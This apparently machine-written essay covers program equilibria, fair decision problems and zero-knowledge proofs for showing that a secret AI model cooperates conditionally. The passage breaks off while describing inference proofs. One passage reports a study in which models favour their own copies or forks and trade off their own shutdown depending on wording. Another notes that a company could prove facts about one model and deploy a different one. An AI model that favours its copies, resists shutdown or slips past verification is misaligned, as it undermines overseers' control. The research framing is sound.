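# Zero-knowledge proofs of model properties as an alternative to proving model identity

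## Why reward a property of a model and not its identity

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have studied these proofs since the 1980s, and researchers now apply them to AI models. Developers usually keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) secret. In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model has a certain property without handing the model over. A simpler check is to compare the model with an approved copy and trust it only if the two match exactly.

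An identity condition rewards an agent only if its code or weights exactly match a stated copy. A property condition rewards any agent that demonstrably has a stated property, whatever its code or weights.

Suppose that two companies, A and B, each send an AI agent to a single exchange of data. Each agent either cooperates, by sending good data, or defects, by sending junk. The agents choose at the same time and never meet again, and neither company lets the other see its weights. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

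| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A earns more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither company gains by switching alone. Each company earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

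### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

The outcome changes if the agents can read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of an action, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The equilibrium program uses both roles by comparing the other player's program with its own text, then cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise.

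If both companies submit this program, the texts match and each company earns 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, A's program defects, and B earns at most 1, so B has no reason to deviate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Tennenholtz also proved a more general result. In any game, programs that compare texts and punish a mismatch can sustain any combination of payoffs the players could jointly reach, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on him.

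Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already described this strategy under the name MIRROR. He added a note as the paper went to print that R. Preston McAfee had reached the result independently in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard had to show that a program can recognise itself, since a program that stored a full copy of its own text would have to store another copy inside that copy, and so on. He wrote a 37-line BASIC program whose second half quotes its first half, and which checks whether the opponent's text has the same form. Howard then imagined a tournament of five MIRROR programs and five that always defect, in which every program plays every other once. With the payoffs above, each defector would score 9 and each MIRROR program 17.

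Howard also used an idea from evolutionary biology to explain why exact matching is so secure. Biologists have imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. Mutants that grow the beard but aren't kind can exploit the carriers. In MIRROR, the label that corresponds to the beard is the program itself, so a program can't have the label without the behavior. Any condition based on a property must be as hard to forge, and a company's unsupported assurance that its agent is cooperative is much easier to fake.

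### Where exact matching fails

Howard saw at once that this security has a drawback. If someone inserts a few extra spaces in one line of a self-recognising program and adjusts its stored copy to match, the new program cooperates with copies of itself but defects against the original. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two such agents, one written in C++ and the other in Python, that defect against each other although their programmers had the same intention.

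The problem is worse with AI models. In practice, an identity check compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that a standard function computes from a file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If a developer rounds the weights to save memory or retrains the model slightly to fix a spelling habit, the hashes no longer match, and both companies' payoffs fall from 3 to 1 even if the model would still make every decision in the data exchange the same way.

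Rivals face a more basic obstacle. Tennenholtz's players can each write down the same three-line program, but two companies that have trained different models in secret cannot submit the same weights unless one gives its model to the other or both switch to somebody else's. B's model may be as cooperative as A's, but B gets no reward for that under an identity condition.

Several authors have tried to extend cooperation beyond identical programs. Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the game. Nakayama later defined a "kinship-recognizing" program, which cooperates with a whole class of similar programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) starts from the idea that agents should sometimes cooperate with opponents that are only similar to them. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz and colleagues, made a more radical change.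 Its programs ignore how the opponent's code is written and search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. These programs already condition on a property of the opponent, but conditions that refer to each other raise a puzzle, which the next section discusses.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether the newer programs cooperate with one another. Three of the four programs it considers search for proofs, and the fourth mostly runs its opponent's program and copies the result. With suitable numerical parameters, every pairing of the four ends in mutual cooperation, and each pair is an equilibrium. The exact-copy program defects against all four, and they defect against it. So conditions on behaviour can be compatible across quite different designs, which is what two companies with different models would need.

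However, all of these programs read the opponent's source code. So do the language-model agents in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which write short programs and exchange them before play, revealing their whole strategy. A company that guards its weights will not disclose its model this way. Duclaux and colleagues point out that outsiders can often query a deployed model without any access to its weights.

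*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) provides some evidence of how current models act when they have only a description of the other party. It placed three models in a simulated economy where agents earn credits to pay for their own upkeep, and varied what each model was told about its counterpart. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for the counterpart as highly as one for itself when the prompt called the counterpart its own "continuation" or its "fork", or described a model with different weights but similar goals. It valued other counterparts' credits less. When asked whether it would accept its own shutdown so that the counterpart could gain 10,000 credits, it usually agreed for a "continuation" and almost never for a "fork", although the two prompts differed only in that word. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every counterpart.

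Perrault and Wilder warn that such behaviour varies greatly with framing, so the numbers are weak evidence about other settings. Still, some models do seem to favour their own copies without being told to, and mentioning similar goals can sometimes have the same effect as mentioning shared identity. In both cases the model acted on an unverified label, as in the green-beard example.

### Fair decision problems

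Decision theorists have a name for what is wrong with rewarding a particular text, and it comes from a dispute over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicts that the agent will take just that box and leave a second box containing $1,000. Agents who reason that the money is already there or not, and so take both boxes, usually leave with $1,000. Their defenders reply that the problem is rigged against rational people.

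Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer that the predictor responds only to the choice she expects, not to how the agent reasons. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. They contrast her with a predictor who pays only those agents that always pick the alphabetically first option because that is their rule. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. "Behaviour" has to include what the agent would do, because Newcomb's predictor acts before the agent does.

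An identity condition fails this test. If someone rewrites the exact-copy program so that its text changes but its output stays the same for every possible opponent, the new version still cooperates with the original, just as the original cooperates with a copy of itself. But the original defects, because the new version's text differs from its own. Against the original, an exact copy therefore earns 3 and the rewritten version earns 0, and no improvement in the rewritten version's decisions could raise its payoff to 3. Rewarding identity encourages developers to ship the approved copy, without giving them any reason to build a different model that behaves as well or better.

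An identity condition can be sensible even if it is "unfair" in the technical sense used here. If B has spent months testing an approved model, matching a hash lets B apply those results to the agent in front of it with little extra work. A property condition can also be unfair, because some properties, such as following causal decision theory or coming out of a particular training procedure, concern how an agent reaches its decisions or came to exist. Even a reward for good conduct on unrelated tests goes beyond the wording of Yudkowsky and Soares, who count only behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

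Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that fairness is hard to define exactly. Imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts as a stored copy of a particular agent, Fiona, would. The payoffs depend only on actions, yet Fiona loses every time, while agents who reason differently can win. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as unfair to Fiona but do not know how to write a general rule that excludes such games. The informal notion is enough for the two companies, because A should care about whether B's agent will cooperate in return and not about whose weights produce that behaviour.

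### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A now needs evidence about the behaviour of a model it cannot see. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) introduced the relevant kind of evidence. In its setting, a prover who knows something tries to convince a verifier who does not trust the prover.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Vera is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same. Paul wants to convince her that they differ without telling her which is which. Vera shows Paul one ball in each hand, then puts them behind her back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. When she brings them out again, Paul says whether she swapped them. He is right every time if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess and has a 1 in 2 chance of being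 right each round. The probability of guessing correctly in 20 rounds in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

The game has the three features that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts, with overwhelming probability.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, no prover can make the verifier accept except with a negligible probability, whatever strategy the prover uses. Vera need not trust Paul at all, only the randomness of her own coin.
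- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Goldwasser and colleagues made this precise by requiring that the verifier could have generated everything she sees by herself, in a reasonable time, from the bare fact that the statement is true. Vera's record of the game is a list of coin tosses with Paul's matching answers beside them, and she could have written that list alone.

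Zero knowledge also has to hold against a verifier who cheats, and the simple game does not meet this requirement. Suppose Vera secretly replaces one of the balls with a third whose colour she wants to know. Paul's answer may now tell her which of the original balls it resembles. Goldwasser and colleagues identified a similar leak in a number-theoretic protocol with the same structure, where a dishonest verifier substitutes a number of her choice and learns something about it from the prover's reply. They then constructed a protocol without that weakness. A company that proves facts about secret weights to a rival faces the same risk, since the rival may choose its questions to extract the model.

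In the data exchange, the chance of a false proof can be surprisingly high and still deter cheating. Suppose A's agent cooperates if B proves the required property and defects otherwise, and B sends an agent that always defects, along with a false proof that succeeds with probability ε. B earns 5 if the proof passes and 1 if it fails, so its expected payoff is 5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. Honest cooperation earns 3, so cheating has a higher expected payoff only if ε is greater than one half. A single round of a test like Vera's would give cheating and honest cooperation the same expected payoff, and 20 rounds would reduce the cheater's expected gain over mutual defection to about four millionths of a point. Larger stakes or repeated attempts call for a smaller ε, which is easy to get by adding rounds. The choice of property matters far more, because if an agent can have the property and still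 defect, B can earn 5 with a valid proof.

The method works for much more than balls and coins. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption exists, there are zero-knowledge proofs for every statement in the class NP, which are roughly the statements that anyone could check quickly if given the right secret. For a model, the secret is the weights. If a computer that has the weights can efficiently confirm that the model has some property, then in principle the developer can prove it without revealing them. The theorem doesn't settle how much computation the proof takes, which can be considerable for a large model.

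### Commitment

A proof about hidden weights must also be tied to particular weights. Otherwise B could prove a fact about one model and later claim that the proof was about another. A commitment prevents this by fixing the weights with a short value published in advance. It must be *hiding*, so that nobody can work out the weights from the value, and *binding*, so that the owner cannot later pass it off as a commitment to different weights.

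Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, give a simple scheme that lets a seller commit to a secret price one binary digit at a time. Two numbers, g and h, are public, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime. To commit to a 0, the seller picks a random secret exponent and publishes g raised to that power. To commit to a 1, she does the same with h. Suppose the prime is 23, g = 2 and h = 3, and she publishes 9. The digit could be 1, because 3² = 9, or 0, because 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. The buyer cannot tell which, so the commitment is hiding.

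A seller who knew both exponents could change what she committed to. But anyone who knows both can also calculate which power of 2 gives 3 (it is the eighth), and finding such a power is a well-known hard problem called the discrete logarithm. It takes a moment to solve when the prime is 23, but no known method on an ordinary computer can solve it in any useful time for a suitable prime of hundreds of digits, so the commitment is binding.

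The obvious alternative is a trusted inspector who examines the model in private and reports whether it qualifies. Canetti and colleagues describe how a similar arrangement failed for Goethe. He left his lawyer a secret minimum price for one of his works so that his publisher would have to make an honest offer, but the lawyer leaked the price, and the publisher could bid exactly that. Their protocol has no intermediary. The designer of an auction or a contract commits to hidden rules, proves that they have certain properties (for instance, that bidders do best by bidding honestly), and later proves that the announced result followed from them. The rules stay secret permanently. An earlier version of the work extended this to players who commit to hidden strategies and prove only selected facts about them, which is close to the position of the two companies.

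Canetti and colleagues warn that a zero-knowledge proof establishes only one exact formal statement, and that in many applications nobody is sure what that statement should be. The problem is worse for AI because, while economists broadly agree on what makes an auction sound, there is no comparable agreement on what makes a model cooperative.

### Three different claims about a model

Discussions of "verifying a model" often conflate claims about the model's identity, its output, and a property it has. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and the three have very different value in the data exchange.

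An identity claim is a claim that a model's weights match a given hash or commitment. It is useful to A only if A already knows something about the model with that hash. If B's model is new and secret, A learns only that some fixed file exists.

A claim about a model's output is a claim that a committed model gave a certain answer to a certain input. Most existing work on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning tries to prove claims of this kind, as the survey in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) shows, and a later section explains how such a proof is computed. The proof would let a customer confirm that a paid service had run the model it advertised. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, it can harm the player who provides it. If B proves before play that its model's move in this game is "cooperate", A can defect and get 5 while B gets 0. A proof of one output also doesn't show what the model would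 do if the input were even slightly different.

The property that supports cooperation is conditional. B's agent must cooperate with agents that cooperate with it and defect against the rest. A proof of this property would leave A with no profitable way to cheat. After a harmless edit or a change of developer, B could commit to the new weights and prove the same property again.

A property proof still covers only the committed weights. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap for data. Agents prove that a private value satisfies a policy instead of sending the value or vouching for it, but the proof covers only the value the agent committed to, which may differ from the one in the company's records. Substituting a model is just as easy. B could commit to a cooperative model, prove that it is cooperative, and send a different one to the exchange.

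## Stating the property that earns the payoff

A wants B's agent to cooperate with agents that cooperate and to defect against the rest. Nobody can prove this property as stated, because it doesn't specify what the model receives as input, which outputs count as cooperation, or how the model could know what kind of agent it faces. An unconditional promise to cooperate would be easier to prove, but *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The property therefore has to refer to the other agent, in a form that a proof can cover.

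### A referee that sends one bit

Suppose the two companies appoint a referee and publish a condition. Each company commits to its model and sends the referee a zero-knowledge proof that the model meets the condition. The referee checks both proofs without needing access to the weights, then sends each model a single bit, which is 1 if the other company's proof passed and 0 if it failed or never arrived. Each model reads its bit and answers "cooperate" or "defect".

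A model can respond to a single bit in only four ways. The *weak condition* requires it to cooperate on 1. The *strict condition* requires it to cooperate on 1 and also to defect on 0. If A submits a conditional cooperator, which meets both conditions, B's options are as follows:

| B's model | On 1 | On 0 | Meets weak? | Meets strict? | B earns (weak) | B earns (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
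| Conditional cooperator | cooperate | defect | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Unconditional cooperator | cooperate | cooperate | yes | no | 3 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | defect | defect | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Contrarian | defect | cooperate | no | no | 1 | 1 |

A's proof passes, so B's model always receives a 1. If B submits a defector or a contrarian, B has no valid proof, so A's model receives a 0 and defects, and both companies earn 1. If B has a valid proof but withholds it, A's model defects while B's, which still receives a 1, cooperates, and B earns 0. No choice earns B more than 3, and the same holds for A, so a pair of conditional cooperators is a Nash equilibrium under either condition.

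This is an equilibrium between companies that choose their models before the bits arrive. A model that receives a 1 and picks whichever answer has the higher payoff from that point on will defect, since it can no longer change the other model's bit. But a model that chooses this way meets neither condition, so its company earns 1. The model is in the same position as an agent who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

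*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves a closely related theorem for agents that each observe a number measuring how much their policies differ. For any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other player could hold them to, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. This holds even when the measure can only be 0 or 1, so one bit is enough in principle. However, the measure used in the proof is 0 only if the opponent has submitted exactly the expected policy, so it indicates identity. The referee's bit indicates a property instead, so two companies with quite different models can both earn 3.

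### Should an unconditional cooperator be punished?

The two conditions give different results only when B's model cooperates whatever it receives. Under the weak condition, its proof passes and both companies earn 3. Under the strict condition, the proof fails, so A's model defects, and A earns 5 while B earns 0.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defines two programs that differ in nearly the same way. FairBot cooperates with any opponent that it can prove will cooperate with it, including one that cooperates with everybody. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, so it defects against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues regard FairBot's cooperation with the unconditional cooperator as a mistake. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put him in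 hospital but almost certainly won't, so he is formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates. Going out would count as cooperating with the virus, but nobody would infect his friends in order to return its cooperation.

The example works because nobody cares what happens to the virus. But B's model belongs to a company that has done A no harm, and punishing it lowers the two companies' combined payoff from 6 to 5. A better argument for the strict condition is that it keeps defectors out over time. Suppose many companies meet in random pairs. Under the weak condition, unconditional cooperators earn as much as conditional ones, so nothing stops their share from growing. If their share is x and the rest are conditional cooperators, a newcomer that always defects earns 5 against an unconditional cooperator and 1 against a conditional one, an average of 1 + 4x. Once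 x exceeds one half, the newcomer earns more than the 3 that cooperators earn from each other. Under the strict condition, a company with an unconditional cooperator earns nothing from conditional cooperators, so it soon has a reason to change its model.

This argument matters little for a single exchange between two companies, where the weak condition is simpler and more lenient. The strict condition makes more sense as a standing rule for a large market.

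### Mutual defection is still an equilibrium

If both companies submit unconditional defectors, both models receive a 0 and each company earns 1. A company that switched to a conditional cooperator would still earn 1, because its model would receive a 0 and defect. Switching to either of the other two responses would earn it 0. Neither company can gain by switching alone, so a property condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

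The experiments in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* suggest that this matters in practice. When two randomly initialised agents took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection, even though cooperative equilibria existed. Agents found partly cooperative equilibria only after first being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

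If proofs are free, mutual defection is only a weak equilibrium. A company that expects defection loses nothing by submitting a conditional cooperator, and it earns 3 instead of 1 if the other company has done the same. If each proof instead costs c points, a conditional cooperator that meets a defector earns 1 − c, so a company that expects defection does better by defecting without a proof. Mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as c is no more than 2, but each company needs some confidence in the other before it pays for a proof.

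### Turning the condition into a statement to prove

Let M be the committed model, and let x₁ and x₀ be the full prompts that contain a 1 and a 0. The weak condition is then

M(x₁) = "cooperate",

and the strict condition adds

M(x₀) = "defect".

To make these statements precise, the prompt has to be fixed word for word, apart from the bit, and the model has to use deterministic decoding. Deterministic decoding means the model always picks its most probable next word, or follows some other rule without chance, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Since only the bit varies, there are two possible inputs. A proof of the model's output on one of these inputs is an inference proof. The weak condition needs one inference proof, and the strict condition needs two.

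A theorem of Barasz and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. It concerns programs that act only on what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour. If such a program considers only how the opponent acts towards the program itself, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. To tell those two opponents apart, it has to check how the opponent treats some third party. In the referee's game, the prompt with a 0 plays the role of that third party.

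Zero knowledge limits what A learns to the proven statement, but that statement can itself be revealing. A strict proof reveals to A everything B's model would do in this game. Canetti and colleagues' definition of a hidden mechanism allows for this by letting players learn whatever follows from the proven properties and the outcome together. There is little to reveal when the input is one bit, but if the condition is richer, a company should work out what a rival could infer before it agrees to the wording.

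The companies cannot skip the proof and rely on how models usually behave. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was, sampling each decision ten times. When similarity was not mentioned, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. Six models went from never cooperating at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Cooperation by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at 70% of samples at a score of 80%, then fell to zero at higher scores.

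Small changes in the prompt also had large effects. Three models cooperated when the prompt merely mentioned that a score existed but was unavailable, and some cooperated much less when it described the players' differences instead of their similarity. The models' written reasoning helps explain the variation. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, while GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as independent and so defected even at 100%. These experiments used a similarity score rather than a referee's bit, and ten samples give only rough percentages. Still, the differences are far too large for A to assume that an unknown model will cooperate when it receives a 1, or that a proof about one wording will apply to another.

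Random sampling, which most chatbots use by default, complicates the statement to be proved, because a model that cooperates in 70% of samples has no single answer. The companies could make the answer definite by publishing a random seed after both have committed to their models and treating it as part of the prompt. Otherwise the condition becomes a statistical claim about how often the model cooperates.

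A larger difficulty arises if the agents can talk. Suppose that B's model receives the bit along with a message of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from A's agent, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages. "Cooperates on 1" now has to mean "cooperates on 1 whatever the message", and nobody can establish this universal property with a separate inference proof for each message. Proofs for a few sample messages give limited assurance, because a cleverly written message might still change the model's usual answer. If the companies can manage with a fixed form instead of free text, they have a strong reason to use one.

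The proof also covers only the model's answer. A model that outputs "cooperate" has not yet sent any data, so the exchange needs some mechanism to send the promised data after that answer.

### Conditions that refer to each other

The referee's condition doesn't refer to what the other model will do. A more natural condition, "cooperate if and only if the other agent cooperates," does, but it doesn't determine what happens when both agents adopt it, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. If B's agent instead does the opposite of A's, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. The agents can't find out what to do by running each other either, because A's agent would run B's, B's would run A's, and neither run would ever finish.

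The referee avoids this by putting the steps in order. Each company proves how its model responds to a bit before any bit exists. The bits depend only on the proofs, and the actions depend only on the bits. The companies need little trust in the referee's judgment, since anyone can recheck a proof, but they must trust that the bits are delivered correctly. If B ran its own model and controlled its input, it could feed a conditional cooperator a false 0. The model would defect, as B had proved it would, while A's model cooperated, and B would earn 5.

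#### Provability logic

FairBot confronts the circle directly, by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also state facts about programs. Two FairBots seem bound to wait for each other in vain. In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed and Barasz and colleagues later published. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The argument runs as follows:

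1. If there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, the first one will find it and cooperate, and the other way round.
2. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code alone, so Peano arithmetic can itself prove it.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P.
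5. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

The conclusion assumes that the axioms are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states this assumption when it repeats the derivation. The conclusion also depends on the wording of the rule. Two programs that cooperate *unless* they can prove that the other will defect would both defect, by the same five steps. The two rules sound almost alike in English, which is a good reason to write such conditions formally before relying on them.

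No real computer can search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters and showed that two FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether they would, and all of them first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument. His theorem also covers pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and each searches long enough proofs to account for the length of the other's code. The theorem guarantees that a large enough k exists but doesn't give its value for any real program.

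PrudentBot's extra check needs slightly stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic. Showing that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector requires showing that Peano arithmetic has no proof that the defector cooperates. It would have such a proof if it were inconsistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom for this check only.

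This method is poorly suited to neural networks. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large network's output by reasoning from its code. An inference proof avoids this problem because the prover runs the network and proves that the run was correct. But the run needs a definite input, and a circular condition doesn't supply one.

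#### Simulation that stops at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids logic. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops with probability ε at every level. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten runs on average. The last run cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

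An unconditional defector gains little against such a program. With ε = 0.1, it earns 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average. An opponent that defects with a small probability d gains about 2d, because a successful defection earns 5 instead of 3. But the program copies a simulated defection with probability (1 − ε)d, and the opponent loses 3 each time. The opponent gains overall only if 2 is greater than 3(1 − ε), so cooperation is stable as long as ε is at most one third. In a later note, Oesterheld gives a limit of two thirds for a version of the game in which a successful defection earns only 4.

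With more than two players, the method's simulations can multiply without end. If a program simulates two opponents, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below one half. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same random sequence, which they use to stop together. With such a sequence, simulation can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold him down to. Without it, simulation cannot sustain some of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's copy-comparing programs can.

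Simulation also fails if a program can detect that it is being simulated, because it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. The referee's game avoids this problem as long as the proof uses the same prompt as the real game.

Neither approach works directly for companies that keep their weights secret. B could answer simulated queries on A's behalf and attach an inference proof to each reply, but every level of the simulation would need its own proof. The referee's single round is much simpler for two models with secret weights.

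### Disclosing private information on conditions

A company may hold other secrets that affect a deal, such as what its data are worth, and it may be willing to share them only with a partner that won't exploit them. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study this problem through an example of two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and country 2 accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, a strong country 2 fights, which harms both countries.

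Country 2 could let inspectors in to see how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also learn the location of a weak point, which country 1 could then attack. So country 2 refuses the inspection and the war goes ahead, although both sides would have preferred a settlement based on the facts.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a "commitment device", a binding rule that reads the other players' devices and determines how the player acts and whom the player tells. In the equilibrium they construct, each device discloses its owner's information to every player who has submitted the expected device. If all the devices are as expected, everyone plays the agreed actions. If a player deviates, the others share information among themselves, keep it from the deviator and punish him. So Country 2 would open its bases only to an opponent already bound to offer the agreed split and not to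 attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain exactly the payoffs that are feasible and "interim individually rational". A payoff is interim individually rational if each player, knowing only his own private information, expects at least as much as he could get if the others punished him and told him nothing. The result extends Forges's 2013 work and covers efficient outcomes that earlier theorems excluded. Forges had to rule out any arrangement in which a player would gain by lying about his information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that restriction because their players can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

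The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- Players can verifiably disclose their private information.
- They start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is.
- Their devices are binding and can read one another.
- Everyone can observe a random signal that nobody controls, which lets the players coordinate their actions.

Zero-knowledge proofs could help with the first of these. If a trusted body had certified the military figures, country 2 could prove that its army was strong without showing where it was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton find that partial disclosure is sometimes enough for an efficient outcome, though in other cases conditional disclosure is still necessary.

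The devices in the theorem recognise each other by identity, so they are fragile in the same way as exact matching. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a version from programs that simulate each other, extending Oesterheld's method. These programs cooperate with any others that disclose and cooperate in return. A player who cheats can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01. The programs also occasionally punish an opponent that would have cooperated.

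*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that this approach requires agents to reveal their models' source code, which may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a rival who reads the code may also find secrets in it. They suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computing environment that releases only their decisions, or that the parties could use secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods for computing a joint result while keeping each party's inputs private. They accept that no current AI system or human institution is as transparent and as able to commit as their model assumes, and present it as an ideal to work towards.

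### Which conditions are fair

A condition can support cooperation and still reward the wrong property. In a fair decision problem, payoffs depend only on what an agent does or would do. A condition is therefore unfair if it could give different payoffs to two models that produce the same output on every possible input.

The weak and strict conditions both pass, since they refer only to the answers on x₁ and x₀. What a model *would* do on a 0 counts as behaviour, even though no model receives a 0 when both companies comply. Barasz and colleagues proved more generally that FairBot, PrudentBot and all other programs that act only on what they can prove about an opponent's actions must treat two opponents alike if the two provably behave alike. The exact-copy program can treat such opponents differently.

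In practice, the computation that proofs require can make even these conditions unfair to large models, although the rule doesn't mention size. If B's model is so large that B can't produce an inference proof, the rule treats it like a defector, while a smaller model with identical behaviour earns 3.

Conditions on a model's internals fail the test outright. Such a condition might require a certain architecture, or a low reading from a detector that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Two models could give the same answers to everything and still differ in these respects, so one would earn 3 and the other 1. A condition on training history can even separate two models with identical weights if only one company followed the approved procedure, which an identity condition on the weights would not do.

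Unfair conditions may still be worth having. When agents exchange free-form messages and nobody can prove how a model will respond to every possible message, its internals or training may be the best evidence of how it will behave. A company that accepts such evidence will probably turn away some models that would have cooperated, and give developers a reason to imitate the approved method instead of improving how their models behave.

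A condition can pass the test and still not be sensible. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. TrollBot responds purely to behaviour, but the behaviour it rewards is cooperating with a program that always defects. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld said that most people would probably agree that payoffs should depend on behaviour, but that he didn't think this was enough. He added that researchers usually leave the related idea of a "robust" equilibrium informal.

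His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a further difficulty. Suppose someone rewrites the exact-copy program to defect if the texts differ and otherwise cooperate. The two versions express the same policy but behave differently, because each cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A rule that depends only on behaviour could therefore treat them differently and still count as fair. The problem can't arise in the one-bit game, where neither model receives any text from the other.

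A condition on outputs can even amount to a test of identity. Suppose that A's approved model has learned to answer one obscure prompt with a secret 200-digit number, and that the condition rewards any model that gives this answer. The condition refers only to an output and treats any two models with the same outputs equally. But only a copy of the approved model, or a model whose developer has obtained the number, could meet it, and the number has nothing to do with whether the model will send good data. To avoid this, the companies should choose inputs that can arise in the exchange and outputs that affect what the other side receives.

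## Committing to hidden weights and proving one output

To meet the weak condition, company B must prove that its model answers "cooperate" when the prompt contains a 1, without showing anyone the weights. The referee, who acts as the verifier, knows the prompt, the claimed answer and the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and the operations they perform. B, the prover, also knows the weights. An inference proof then takes five steps:

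1. B converts its weights to integers and publishes a commitment to them.
2. B runs the model on the prompt in integer arithmetic and records every intermediate value.
3. The architecture supplies a list of equations, called constraints, that these values satisfy only if B computed each layer correctly.
4. B proves that the constraints hold without revealing the values.
5. The referee checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

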